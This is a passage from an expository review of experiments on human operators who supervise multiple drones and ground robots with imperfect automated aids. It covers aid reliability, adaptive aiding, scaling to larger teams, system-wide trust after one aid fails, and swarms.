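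Low scorers with a miss-prone aid did worse on all tasks. Chen and Barnes looked for signs that they were saving effort on one task to spend it on another and found none, so their poorer performance looks more like a limit on how well they could divide their attention than a choice.

Spatial ability, which the experimenters measured with puzzles such as comparing rotated cubes, affected route changes more than reliability did. With the 60% miss-prone version, operators with high spatial ability made 74% of the route changes and those with low ability made 56%, a gap of 18 points, compared with 10 points between the two reliability levels. High-ability operators also found more insurgents, especially in the crowded missions. They opened the video thumbnails more often, which suggests that they scanned the screen more actively. Gunners with high spatial ability also found more hostile targets.

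In the RoboLeader experiment, people who often played video games responded to the gauges faster and did better overall. This doesn't show that gaming trains operators, because people who are already quick at such tasks may be more likely to enjoy games.

Trust questionnaires revealed almost none of these differences. In both studies, people with high and low attention scores reported about the same trust in the aid, although they used it differently. RoboLeader's operators also gave similar trust ratings to the miss-prone and false-alarm-prone versions.

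Chen and Barnes recommend choosing robot operators for spatial ability, as US Air Force researchers have recommended for drone crews. If the military selects operators this way, results from a general sample probably overstate the harm a miss-prone aid would do in service.

### One alarm at a time or all at once

When several robots need help at the same time, an aid can also decide which one the operator should deal with first. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, using a task where operators directed a team of robots and fixed the ones that failed. Some operators saw all the current alarms, while others saw one at a time, starting with the shortest job.

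Taking the shortest job first keeps the average wait low. Suppose three robots need 10, 20 and 60 seconds of the operator's time. If the operator serves them in that order, they wait 0, 10 and 30 seconds, or about 13 seconds on average. In the opposite order, they wait 0, 60 and 80 seconds, or about 47 seconds on average.

Chien and colleagues tested each of the two displays with alarms that were 90% reliable and alarms that were 50% reliable. Operators with the more reliable alarms fixed a larger share of the failures and turned to new problems sooner. Performance was the same with both displays. When alerts were more frequent, performance was better but workload was also higher.

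Software can therefore pick the order of an operator's work without an obvious loss, though it brought no gain in this experiment. The gap between 50% and 90% reliability is too wide to tell at what point between them an alarm becomes worth having. Showing one alarm at a time could also make false alarms more harmful, because an operator who can't see the other alarms can't skip a doubtful one for a likelier one.

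### Aids that switch on under load

Some researchers have proposed adaptive aiding, in which the aid comes on only when the operator needs it, in the hope that operators will stay practiced and alert the rest of the time. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested this approach with 16 young adults who supervised one drone and one ground robot in five-minute missions.

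The operators identified 20 possible targets from the drone, got the ground robot moving again each time it stopped, and answered radio calls. They also pressed a key whenever an icon on the map changed position. People are bad at noticing such changes when busy, which makes the task a sensitive test of overload. The aid was a program that identified the drone's targets for the operator.

One condition had no aid. In another, the aid came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at that point only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the four changes so far. The table gives results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which operators rated for the whole mission.

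| Measure | No aid | Aid always comes on | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People detected icon changes better and had a lower workload with the adaptive aid than with the fixed one, but their situation awareness did not differ significantly. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute these gains to giving help to the people who need it, when they need it.

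Withholding help from operators who were coping can't have produced a large difference between the adaptive and fixed conditions, because it happened in only four missions. Sixteen people flew four missions each in the adaptive condition, and the aid came on in 60 of the 64. In those 60, operators got the same help at the same moment as in the fixed condition. Leaving out the operators from the other four missions did not change the statistical results. Something else must have caused the gap, and it isn't clear what.

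The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of automation mistakes, because Parasuraman and colleagues give no error rate for the target recognizer. They mainly measured the benefit of relieving a busy operator of a task.

De Visser and Parasuraman used an imperfect aid with air and ground vehicles in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (2011). The aid was a target recognizer with low, medium or high reliability. Operator and recognizer together did better than either alone. In a second experiment, the researchers compared no aid, a fixed aid and an adaptive aid that switched on depending on task load. Operators with the adaptive aid reported more trust, more self-confidence and less workload.

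Adaptive aiding is risky when the aid is unreliable, because the aid comes on when the operator is busiest and checking it takes the most attention away from other work. Operators then have the most reason to obey or ignore the aid without looking at the raw data, so they are more likely to miss errors they would catch in a quieter moment. Raja Parasuraman and Michael Barnes, who worked on the Army's adaptive aiding program, argue in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that decisions should be only moderately automated unless the aid is completely reliable.

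The trigger for offering help can also be wrong. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017) describes a robot that offers help when several physiological measures suggest that its human teammate is overloaded. People's bodies respond very differently to the same load, so the system needs a workload model that accounts for individual differences. Like any other yes-or-no detection aid, this model can miss an overloaded operator, who then gets no help, or raise a false alarm that interrupts an operator who is coping.

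### Missing baselines, young volunteers and short sessions

The experiment with an imperfect RoboLeader compared a miss-prone version with a false-alarm-prone one but had no unaided group, so its results can't locate a crossover point. The companion experiment did have an unaided group. With four robots, unaided operators found 75% of the targets and operators with a perfect RoboLeader found 77%. Situation awareness and workload did not differ significantly either. The clear benefit was shorter missions, about 21 minutes instead of 24, because RoboLeader's routes were more efficient.

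The gap between that unaided 75% and the 59% that operators found with a miss-prone RoboLeader doesn't show that the aid did harm, because the tasks differed. Operators in the companion experiment had no gauges to watch and no spoken questions to answer, and they were looking for roadside bombs as well as insurgents. But if a perfect aid adds so little, an imperfect one has little benefit to lose, and a small distraction could make it worse than no aid.

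How reliable an aid must be to be useful depends on the task. In another experiment by Chen and Barnes, operators used their robots to surround a target, which takes more planning than a detour around a hostile area. RoboLeader improved performance at every level of assistance the experiment tested, and operators rated their workload lower than when they did the task by hand. An aid for a task like this could make more mistakes and still be worth having.

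The participants were mostly in their late teens and twenties and had about one to three hours of training. Real operators train for longer, so they may be better at spotting an aid's errors. They may also perform better unaided, in which case an aid of the same quality would help them less.

Sessions were short too. Missions lasted five minutes in the adaptive aiding experiment, 15 in the gunner study and about 30 in the RoboLeader work, and no one worked for more than an hour or so in total. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) had 131 people supervise several drones for longer, with aids of different reliability. Accuracy on the harder surveillance task fell over time, especially with the less reliable aid, and people came to depend on the aid less for that task. Half-hour experiments therefore probably understate what an unreliable aid does to an operator by the end of a shift.

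## Experiments that change the number of vehicles

In Chen and Barnes's experiment with incorrect RoboLeader proposals, every operator supervised four robots. Planners who want one operator to run eight or twelve vehicles need to know whether an unreliable aid does more harm as the number of vehicles grows. Very few experiments have varied both the number of vehicles and the aid's reliability. The next few paragraphs use simple arithmetic to give a rough idea of what to expect, but their figures come from assumed numbers and are not findings.

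### Arithmetic for a growing team

Suppose each of n vehicles has an aid that is right 90% of the time, and the aids make their errors independently. When every aid makes one judgment, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

Suppose also that each vehicle raises six alerts an hour and the operator takes 15 seconds to check each one. Finally, suppose the operator doesn't trust the aids to catch every fault and wants to find any they miss within 30 seconds, the time limit in the Illinois drone simulations. The operator must then look at every vehicle's gauges every 30 seconds, and each look takes two seconds.

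| Vehicles | Chance that at least one aid is wrong | Checking alerts, per hour | Looking for missed faults, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5 min | 4 min |
| 4 | 34% | 6 min | 16 min |
| 8 | 57% | 12 min | 32 min |
| 12 | 72% | 18 min | 48 min |

Both kinds of work grow in proportion to the number of vehicles. The time spent on alerts also depends on how often the aids sound, and a designer can reduce it by raising the alert threshold. Looking for missed faults, however, takes time for every silent vehicle, even if nothing is wrong with any of them. An operator with six minutes an hour for this could check one vehicle's gauges every 20 seconds, but with twelve vehicles could check each one's gauges only every four minutes.

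Each alert is as likely to be true in a larger team as in a smaller one, but the operator receives more false alerts and has less time for each. For example, if 16% of the alerts from one engine aid are true, 16% of the alerts from twelve such aids are also true, and the operator receives twelve times as many false alerts.

The arithmetic is probably too optimistic because it leaves out the time one vehicle may spend waiting while the operator helps another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that including such waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%.

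### When the vehicles share a fault

The chances in the table assume independent errors. But vehicles of the same type run the same software, so a single flaw could make all their aids wrong at once. With eight vehicles, the chance of any error would then stay at 10%, but every error would affect all eight aids. If the errors were independent, two or more aids would be wrong on 19% of rounds, and all eight on about one round in 100 million. The average number of errors per round is 0.8 in both cases.

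A false alarm shared by eight vehicles would produce eight alerts at once. Checking them one at a time would take two minutes, and the last vehicle would wait 1 minute 45 seconds. An operator who recognized the common cause could dismiss all eight alerts after one check, but might also dismiss a real fault in one of the vehicles.

Misses are harder to catch when all the vehicles' aids have the same flaw. If only one drone's aid fails, the operator may notice that its reports differ from the others', but aids that fail in the same way give matching reports. A shared flaw also removes the benefit of sending several vehicles to search the same place. If four aids each miss 10% of targets independently, all four will miss the same target once in 10,000 times, compared with once in ten if their flaws are identical.

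Real faults can also affect a whole team of vehicles at once, for example when ice forms on every aircraft or a radio link fails. All the alerts are then true, and the operator has to deal with the vehicles one by one. According to Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, operators could focus on only one issue at a time, and NASA researchers consistently heard that operators could not monitor several vehicles at once and needed automation for routine work so that they would be free for emergencies. This was feedback, not a measurement of how people perform when several vehicles fail together.

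### Five experiments on team size

Five experiments are the most relevant to how an aid's effect changes with the number of vehicles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes two of them. In one, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people attack targets with simulated drones. In the other, Levinthal and Wickens (2006) had people look for targets with imperfect aids.

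The University of Illinois group had earlier compared one drone with two (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005). The technical report behind that work is *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003). *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) compared four robots with eight in the companion experiment to the study of an imperfect RoboLeader. At the US Air Force Academy, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre compared three drones with five in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (2004).

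| Experiment | Vehicles | Aids | Participants | Did it cross reliability with number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues | 1, 2 or 4 drones | 95% or 100% correct | – | Yes |
| Levinthal and Wickens | 2 or 4 drones | 60% false-alarm-prone, 60% miss-prone or 90% reliable | – | Yes |
| Wickens and colleagues | 1 or 2 drones | None, a perfect alert or a perfect autopilot | 36 | Only no aid against a perfect one |
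| Chen and colleagues, RoboLeader | 4 or 8 ground robots | None or a perfect route planner | 30 | Only no aid against a perfect one |
| Nelson and colleagues | 3 or 5 drones | One route planner that was sometimes wrong | 24 | No |

Chen and colleagues don't give the number of participants in the first two experiments. The abstract for the Illinois experiment lists 24 pilots, but the method section describes 36, which matches the statistical tests.

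### Perfect aids and a larger team

The student pilots in the Illinois experiment had the same tasks as in the group's later drone simulations, with a separate monitor, joystick and keypad for each drone. Twelve pilots did every task without automated help. Another twelve heard an alarm for each failure and had their instructions read aloud, and the last twelve had an autopilot. Every pilot flew one mission with one drone and another with two.

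| Measure | No aid, 1 → 2 drones | Alert, 1 → 2 drones | Autopilot, 1 → 2 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures detected | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to detect a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Camouflaged targets found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |

The alert helped more with two drones than with one. It saved 3.6 seconds per failure with one drone and 7.0 seconds with two. It also raised the detection rate by 7 percentage points with one drone and 25 with two, but the interaction was not statistically significant, so the larger gain in detection could be due to chance. Adding the second drone significantly slowed detection for pilots with no aid or an autopilot, but not for those with the alert.

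The alert helped only with the failures. Pilots who had it found no more camouflaged targets than the unaided pilots, and both groups' detection rates fell by 17 percentage points when they took on a second drone. The autopilot greatly improved the search with one drone and with two. All three groups gave the same priority to their main mission, and their reports from the given coordinates were about as accurate with two drones as with one.

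In the same experiment, when a task on one monitor overlapped with a task on the other, unaided pilots took longer to finish both than they would have by doing one and then the other. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots were switching back and forth and losing time at each switch. The alert and the autopilot both reduced this loss. The researchers didn't analyze overlaps in which both drones had failures at the same time, so the results can't show how pilots would handle a shared fault.

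With two drones, a perfect alert lets the pilot ignore two sets of gauges. If the alert missed some failures, the pilot would have to watch both sets, on monitors more than 30 degrees of visual angle apart. Misses should therefore hurt performance more with two drones than with one, but the Illinois experiment had no imperfect alert that could test this.

RoboLeader did not help operators more with eight robots than with four. When the number of robots rose from four to eight, the share of targets found fell from 75% to 61% for operators without RoboLeader and from 77% to 63% for those with it. Scores on the five situation awareness questions fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, and workload ratings rose from 64 to 69 out of 100. RoboLeader did not significantly affect any of these measures.

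Operators without RoboLeader enlarged the robots' videos more often than those with it, and the difference was larger with eight robots. This was the only interaction between the aid and the number of robots. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that people with RoboLeader had become complacent, but operators who enlarged the videos more often did not find significantly more targets.

The RoboLeader comparison was a weak test of scaling because each mission had six events that called for a new route, whether there were four robots or eight. Operators with eight robots had twice as many videos to watch but no more proposals to consider, whereas in the arithmetic above, each extra vehicle adds its own alerts. If the number of proposals had doubled with the number of robots, the experiment might have found a larger benefit from a perfect aid and more harm from a bad one.

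### Five drones with a planner that was sometimes wrong

The Air Force Academy experiment more closely resembled real work with an imperfect aid. Software proposed route changes while the drones flew, and the cadets were to accept each change unless the new route entered a threat area or crossed another drone's path. They also had to identify unknown aircraft, pick out enemy tanks in photographs, respond to a warning light and count symbols on the map. Each cadet did an eight-minute session with three drones and another with five.

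| Measure | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Warning-light tasks completed | 91% | 71% |
| Time to accept or reject a new route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |

With five drones, the cadets kept up their performance on the photographs but were slower or less thorough at everything else in the table. They took 40% longer to identify unknown aircraft, even though they had been told to put that task first. They also rated their workload as much higher and their situation awareness as lower.

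Nelson and colleagues report only how long the cadets took over each proposed route, not whether they made the right decision, which matters for a study of unreliable aids. An operator who is short of time might take longer over each proposal, as the cadets did, and still approve more bad ones, but the experiment can't show whether that happened. It also had no unaided group and no second planner with a different error rate.

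No drone broke down during these sessions. Nelson and colleagues suspected that if one had caught fire or been hit by a missile, the results would have supported only two or three drones per operator.

### Imperfect aids and a larger team

Ruff and colleagues compared manual control with management by consent, in which operators approved each of the automation's suggestions, and management by exception, in which they vetoed the bad ones. Operators did best under management by consent, destroying the most targets per missile and taking the least damage to their drones.

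The effect of adding drones depended on the aid's reliability, most clearly for operators' trust. When the aid was always right, trust under management by consent rose as operators took on more drones. When it was right 95% of the time, trust fell as the number of drones grew, under both management by consent and management by exception.

One possible reason is that the total number of errors increases with the number of drones. If each drone's aid is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one aid is wrong on a given round is 5% with one drone and 19% with four. An operator who judges the aids as a group would see more mistakes with four drones, even though each aid is just as reliable. The experiments on whether one faulty aid lowers trust in the others address this more directly.

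With the 95% aid, operators rated their workload higher under management by consent than under management by exception, because they double-checked its suggestions before approving them. Situation awareness declined as the number of drones increased, however the work was divided, and it declined most when operators did everything by hand.

The review by Chen and colleagues mentions these interactions for trust, workload and situation awareness, but not for targets destroyed or damage to the drones. The experiment therefore provides evidence that the number of drones changes how operators feel about an imperfect aid, but much less evidence that it changes how well they perform with one. Even the less reliable aid was far above the 70% crossover estimated from pooled studies, so the experiment can't show how many vehicles an operator can handle with a poor aid.

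The advantage of management by consent was not consistent either. In another experiment by Ruff and colleagues in 2004, with two or four drones, participants hardly used the automated help, and management by consent was not significantly better than management by exception.

Levinthal and Wickens used aids with much higher error rates. Two were 60% reliable, one with three false alarms for every miss and the other with three misses for every false alarm, and a third was 90% reliable. Operators with the false-alarm-prone aid complied less with its alerts and relied on it more when it was silent, while those with the miss-prone aid did the opposite, as Meyer's model predicts. But in the earlier joystick experiment, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

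Operators also responded more slowly with the false-alarm-prone aid than with either of the others, and Levinthal and Wickens concluded that false alarms were more disruptive overall. With RoboLeader, misses had harmed performance more. The results don't contradict each other, because Levinthal and Wickens tested an alerting aid and RoboLeader is a route planner.

The experiment by Levinthal and Wickens could test whether a poor aid does more harm when an operator has four drones instead of two. Chen and colleagues describe the effects of the aids but not whether those effects changed with the number of drones.

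### Why counting vehicles is not enough

Several other experiments, which changed the number of vehicles but not the aid's reliability, suggest that the number of vehicles matters less than the work each one requires. Galster and colleagues had operators supervise four, six or eight drones and found that the number of targets affected workload more than the number of drones did. Operators still chose the right targets with eight drones, but they did significantly worse on a secondary monitoring task than with four or six.

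The display can also make a large difference. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the health of five simulated drones with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators said they couldn't imagine adding a sixth. The researchers then put all the drones' readings together on screen and marked values that were out of range. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. Both times stayed the same when the number of drones was doubled to ten.

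With only five operators, who may also have improved with practice, the exact times mean little. But the result shows why the calculation for missed faults depends so heavily on how long a look takes. If an operator can check ten drones' gauges in one look, guarding against misses takes much less time. Porat and colleagues don't report on wrong markings, though, and an operator who finds faults by looking for colored values will miss any fault the software doesn't mark.

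An experiment by Chadwick (2006) comes closest to testing how misses affect operators as the number of vehicles grows, although it did not study alerts. Operators supervised one, two or four ground robots, which sometimes made errors that the robots themselves could not detect, such as driving along a poor route. Like a miss, such an error produces no alert, so the operator has to notice it. According to Chen and colleagues, the limits of operators' attention were most evident when they had to find and correct these errors.

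Newer experiments have continued to vary the number of vehicles but not reliability. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, gave pilots increasing numbers of drones to control and measured how quickly they looked at the right place when asked where a drone was. *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles* tested teams of two to four air and ground vehicles in easier and harder searches.

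### Whether a larger team needs a more reliable aid

Of the five main experiments, only two varied the number of vehicles and the aid's reliability independently. One compared a perfect aid with a nearly perfect one, and the published review of the other doesn't report how the two factors interacted. The evidence therefore can't support a rule such as "an aid for eight vehicles must be 90% reliable."

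Comparing results from separate experiments won't fill the gap. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, studies of several vehicles are hard to compare because they differ in how much of the work is automated and in what counts as control. In one experiment it reviews, operators retargeted missiles that flew themselves, while the Illinois pilots steered their drones with joysticks.

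It is unclear whether the crossover point should rise or fall as operators supervise more vehicles. Unaided operators do worse with more vehicles, so an aid doesn't have to perform as well to improve on them. In the Illinois experiment, unaided pilots detected 85% of failures with one drone and 73% with two. An alert that caught 80% of failures, never gave a false alarm, and led pilots to stop looking at the gauges would have lowered their detection rate with one drone and raised it with two.

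But supervising more vehicles also leaves less time to check each alert. Operators are then more likely to obey false alarms or ignore true ones, and an aid with many false alarms would have to be more reliable to be worth having. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of error and how quickly the operator can check an alert. The published results of the five experiments don't show which is stronger. A test would need to compare unaided operators with operators using good and poor aids at each number of vehicles, and the number of alerts would have to grow with the number of vehicles.

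## Experiments on whether one faulty aid lowers trust in the others

Ruff and colleagues found that trust in 95% reliable aids fell as operators took on more drones. This would make sense if operators formed a single opinion of all the aids, which psychologists call system-wide trust. The alternative is component-specific trust, in which the operator judges each aid on its own record.

Suppose four drones each have a program that labels targets as enemy or friendly. One program is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right. An operator with component-specific trust checks the first program's labels and relies on the other three as much as if all four were always right. An operator with fully system-wide trust treats all four alike, perhaps as if each were right 92.5% of the time, the average for the four, and so trusts the three accurate programs too little and the faulty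 one too much.

Experimenters can compare operators who have one faulty aid with operators whose aids all work. The pull-down effect is when the first group trusts the good aids less than the second group does. Experimenters can also compare how each operator treats the good aids and the faulty one. An operator may trust the faulty aid least and still trust the good ones less than operators with no faulty aid do, so trust can be partly system-wide.

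### Gauges with one unreliable aid

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, which was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable depending on the condition. The participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability. But Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the sample was small and came from one university, and that the unreliable aid made up half the system.

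Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, with three good aids and one bad one. Participants had no second task, and the bad aid's errors were misses. Trust was again largely system-wide. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), Geels, Rice and colleagues also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

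The largest of these experiments had eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that were perfect. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) report in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* that false alarms and misses by the faulty aid both affected how people used the seven perfect ones. False alarms had the larger effect and reduced both compliance and reliance. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, a journal article by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, covers the same comparison.

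In Meyer's model, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and only with the aid that raises them. Here they also reduced reliance on aids that had never been wrong. The cry-wolf effect could therefore spread to vehicles whose aids had made no errors. A designer who lowers one aid's alert threshold to catch more faults may make operators slower to use the others.

If operators judged every aid by the team's average reliability, one faulty aid would lower trust in the others less in a larger team. One 70% reliable aid among perfect ones brings the average to 92.5% with four aids, 96.3% with eight and 97.5% with twelve. Since 96.3% is still very good, the effect with eight gauges may mean that operators give errors more weight than an average does. Comparing the three sizes of experiment can't settle this, because the experiments also differed in the participants' tasks and the kinds of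 error.

Stephen Rice, a co-author of all these gauge experiments, and his colleagues later found a similar pattern with questionnaires. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the failure, and to rate their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video. Another 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. In both cases, trust was lower after the failure, and they report that the loss spread to devices that had not failed. However, their main statistical test pooled all five devices, so a large drop for the failed device could account for much of the overall loss.

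Age, income, gender and experience with automation did not predict how much trust people lost in the working devices. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails, which explained 21% of the variation in the flight scenario and 18% in the car scenario. People answered that question after imagining the failure and rating the devices, so the scenario may have influenced their answers.

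### Telling operators which drone is unreliable

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) tested whether one faulty aid lowers trust in the others in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. Shaw (2022) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a final report to the US Air Force. Each of the 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets by themselves. A program labeled each target as enemy or friendly. The student could open a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

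The students were in four groups. In two groups, every drone's labels were always right. In the other two, one drone's labels were right 70% of the time and the other three drones' were always right. In each pair, one group learned every drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after each answer, while the other group got neither.

Students who had a bad drone but no information trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Students who had a bad drone and information gave trust ratings that better matched the drones' reliability, but they identified only slightly more targets correctly. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of each drone's accuracy may not be enough to prevent system-wide trust.

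The uninformed students' equal trust in all the drones is weak evidence of a bias, because they could discover the bad drone only by opening photographs and remembering which drone each label came from. An operator who can't tell which aid is making the errors has good reason to be wary of all of them. The informed students are a better test because they knew that three drones were always right, and could have got all of those drones' targets right by accepting the labels without looking.

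Walliser and colleagues describe the effect of information differently. When one drone was inaccurate and students had performance information, they were less accurate, checked more often and for longer, and trusted the three perfect drones less. The two accounts are compatible if Walliser and colleagues were comparing these students with informed students whose drones were all perfect, rather than with uninformed students. Information would then help operators recognize the bad drone, but they would still trust the others less than they would in a perfect team.

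### Making the aids look different, and using trained pilots

If operators lump aids together because they seem alike, making the aids more distinct might help. Lopez (2022) tested this in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. The 82 participants used a system with four automated components, one of which dropped to 60% reliability partway through. When all four components spoke with the same voice, people reported less trust in all of them. When each had its own voice, people reported less trust only in the faulty one. With either design, though, people kept using the other three components as before.

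*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six missions in a cockpit simulator, each with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable. The pilots reported any odd behavior and chose one drone to strike a ground target. The unreliable drone added to their workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no clear effect.

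Lyons and colleagues ask in their title whether the pull-down effect is overstated, but with 13 pilots their experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in trust. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. Experience, the task, or both may explain why the pilots' results differed from the students'. The pilots had to watch each drone for errors and report them, so they always knew which drone was at fault.

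### What it costs to treat all the drones alike

The students in Shaw's experiment gave up little by looking at a photograph, because the drones flew themselves. A busier operator who lets one faulty drone lower trust in all of them wastes attention on the good ones. Suppose each of four drones labels 100 targets, and the unreliable one mislabels 30. Each look takes 2.5 seconds and always shows the correct label.

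| What the operator checks | Looking time | Wrong labels accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 30 |
| Every label from the unreliable drone | 4.2 min | 0 |
| A quarter of the labels from every drone | 4.2 min | 22.5 |
| Every label from every drone | 16.7 min | 0 |

The second and third operators spend the same time looking, but the one who spreads the checks evenly misses most of the errors. The fourth catches them all but spends four times as long, mostly on drones that are never wrong. One person can supervise many vehicles only by leaving the reliable ones alone, so time spent checking them limits the size of the team.

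High stakes may make operators take even more work away from good aids. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 people defended a no-fly zone alongside an automated partner. Everyone started with $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 for a poor score. Destroying a red enemy in the partner's area earned 30 points if the person did it and 50 if the partner did. People with $40 at stake intervened in the partner's area more often. They let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher.

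### When it makes sense to judge them together

System-wide trust is a mistake in these experiments because the experimenters gave one aid a fault that the others did not have. In real use, a dirty lens on one drone would be such a fault. But if the drones share a program that confuses two types of truck, they will all make the same mistake, so an error by one is evidence about the others. Shaw suggests that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the parts of a system differ.

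An operator often doesn't know whether a fault affects one drone or all of them. Suppose one in ten labeling programs is flawed and right only 70% of the time, while the rest are always right. Before seeing any errors, the operator should expect each drone to be right 97% of the time. Then drone 1 makes a mistake, so its program must be flawed. The operator should still expect drone 2 to be right 97% of the time if the drones run different programs, but only 70% if they all run the same one. An operator who thinks these two cases are equally likely should expect about 84%.

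That suspicion should fade quickly. If the operator checks five of drone 2's labels and all are right, the estimate rises to 95%, and after ten correct labels it is 99%. It therefore makes sense to check the whole team after one drone's first error, but not to keep checking drones that have since proved accurate. Operators also need to know where a fault is, not just how accurate each drone is, because they can leave the other drones alone if the fault is in one drone's camera but need to check every drone if it is in the shared software.

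### Swarms and other groups of robots

A swarm is a large group of robots that each follow simple rules based on what their neighbors do. According to *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), swarms usually consist of similar robots with no central controller, which helps them keep working when some members fail. An operator who stops trusting the whole swarm because a few robots fail may therefore abandon a mission that would have succeeded.

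In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) had 23 people work with a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. The participant could then change the swarm's direction once, and earned 10 cents for every target the swarm found. Changing direction quickly might be a sign of lost trust.

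| Robots that failed | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Intention to rely on the swarm (1 to 5) | Time before changing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 s |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 s |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 s |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 s |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 s |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 s |

Ratings tended to fall as more robots failed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pandemic cut the experiment short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculated that it was too small to detect effects of the size they observed. People's ratings were also unrelated to how soon they changed the swarm's direction.

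Two other experiments by the same researchers did find an effect. In 2020, people who watched recordings of swarms were less willing to rely on those that had lost more robots. That could be reasonable, since a swarm missing half its robots may find fewer targets. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment that controlled for how many targets the swarm found. People were still less willing to rely on swarms with more failed robots, and thought these swarms were worse at finding targets and exploring the terrain.

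The finding extends to much larger groups, but only loosely, because the swarm experiments measured trust in the whole group, whereas the gauge and drone experiments measured trust in the aids that still worked. An operator could trust every working robot completely and still doubt that enough of them were left.

Other research also often treats the group as a unit. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people directed a ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could control only the ring's width, so an operator who distrusted one robot could not act on that distrust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that a leading model of trust in automation does not address groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread through a network.

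With two operators, distrust can also pass from one to the other. In the *TIP* (2023) experiment, two people worked with two drones and told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used. Each then updated their trust in the drone the other had used.

Trusting the whole group more also has a drawback. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020) reports that when a swarm was more reliable, people correctly accepted its actions more often but correctly rejected them less often.

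## Experiments with highly reliable aids that rarely fail

As with the swarm, people often become less likely to reject an aid's wrong actions as its reliability rises. Their checks rarely find an error, so they check less often and may be looking elsewhere when one occurs. Operators can therefore still struggle to catch the few errors of an aid whose reliability is well above the crossover point.

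### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an aid less often than the situation requires, usually because the aid has been right so far. Automation bias means relying on the aid's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because the aid gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where the operator acts on wrong advice.

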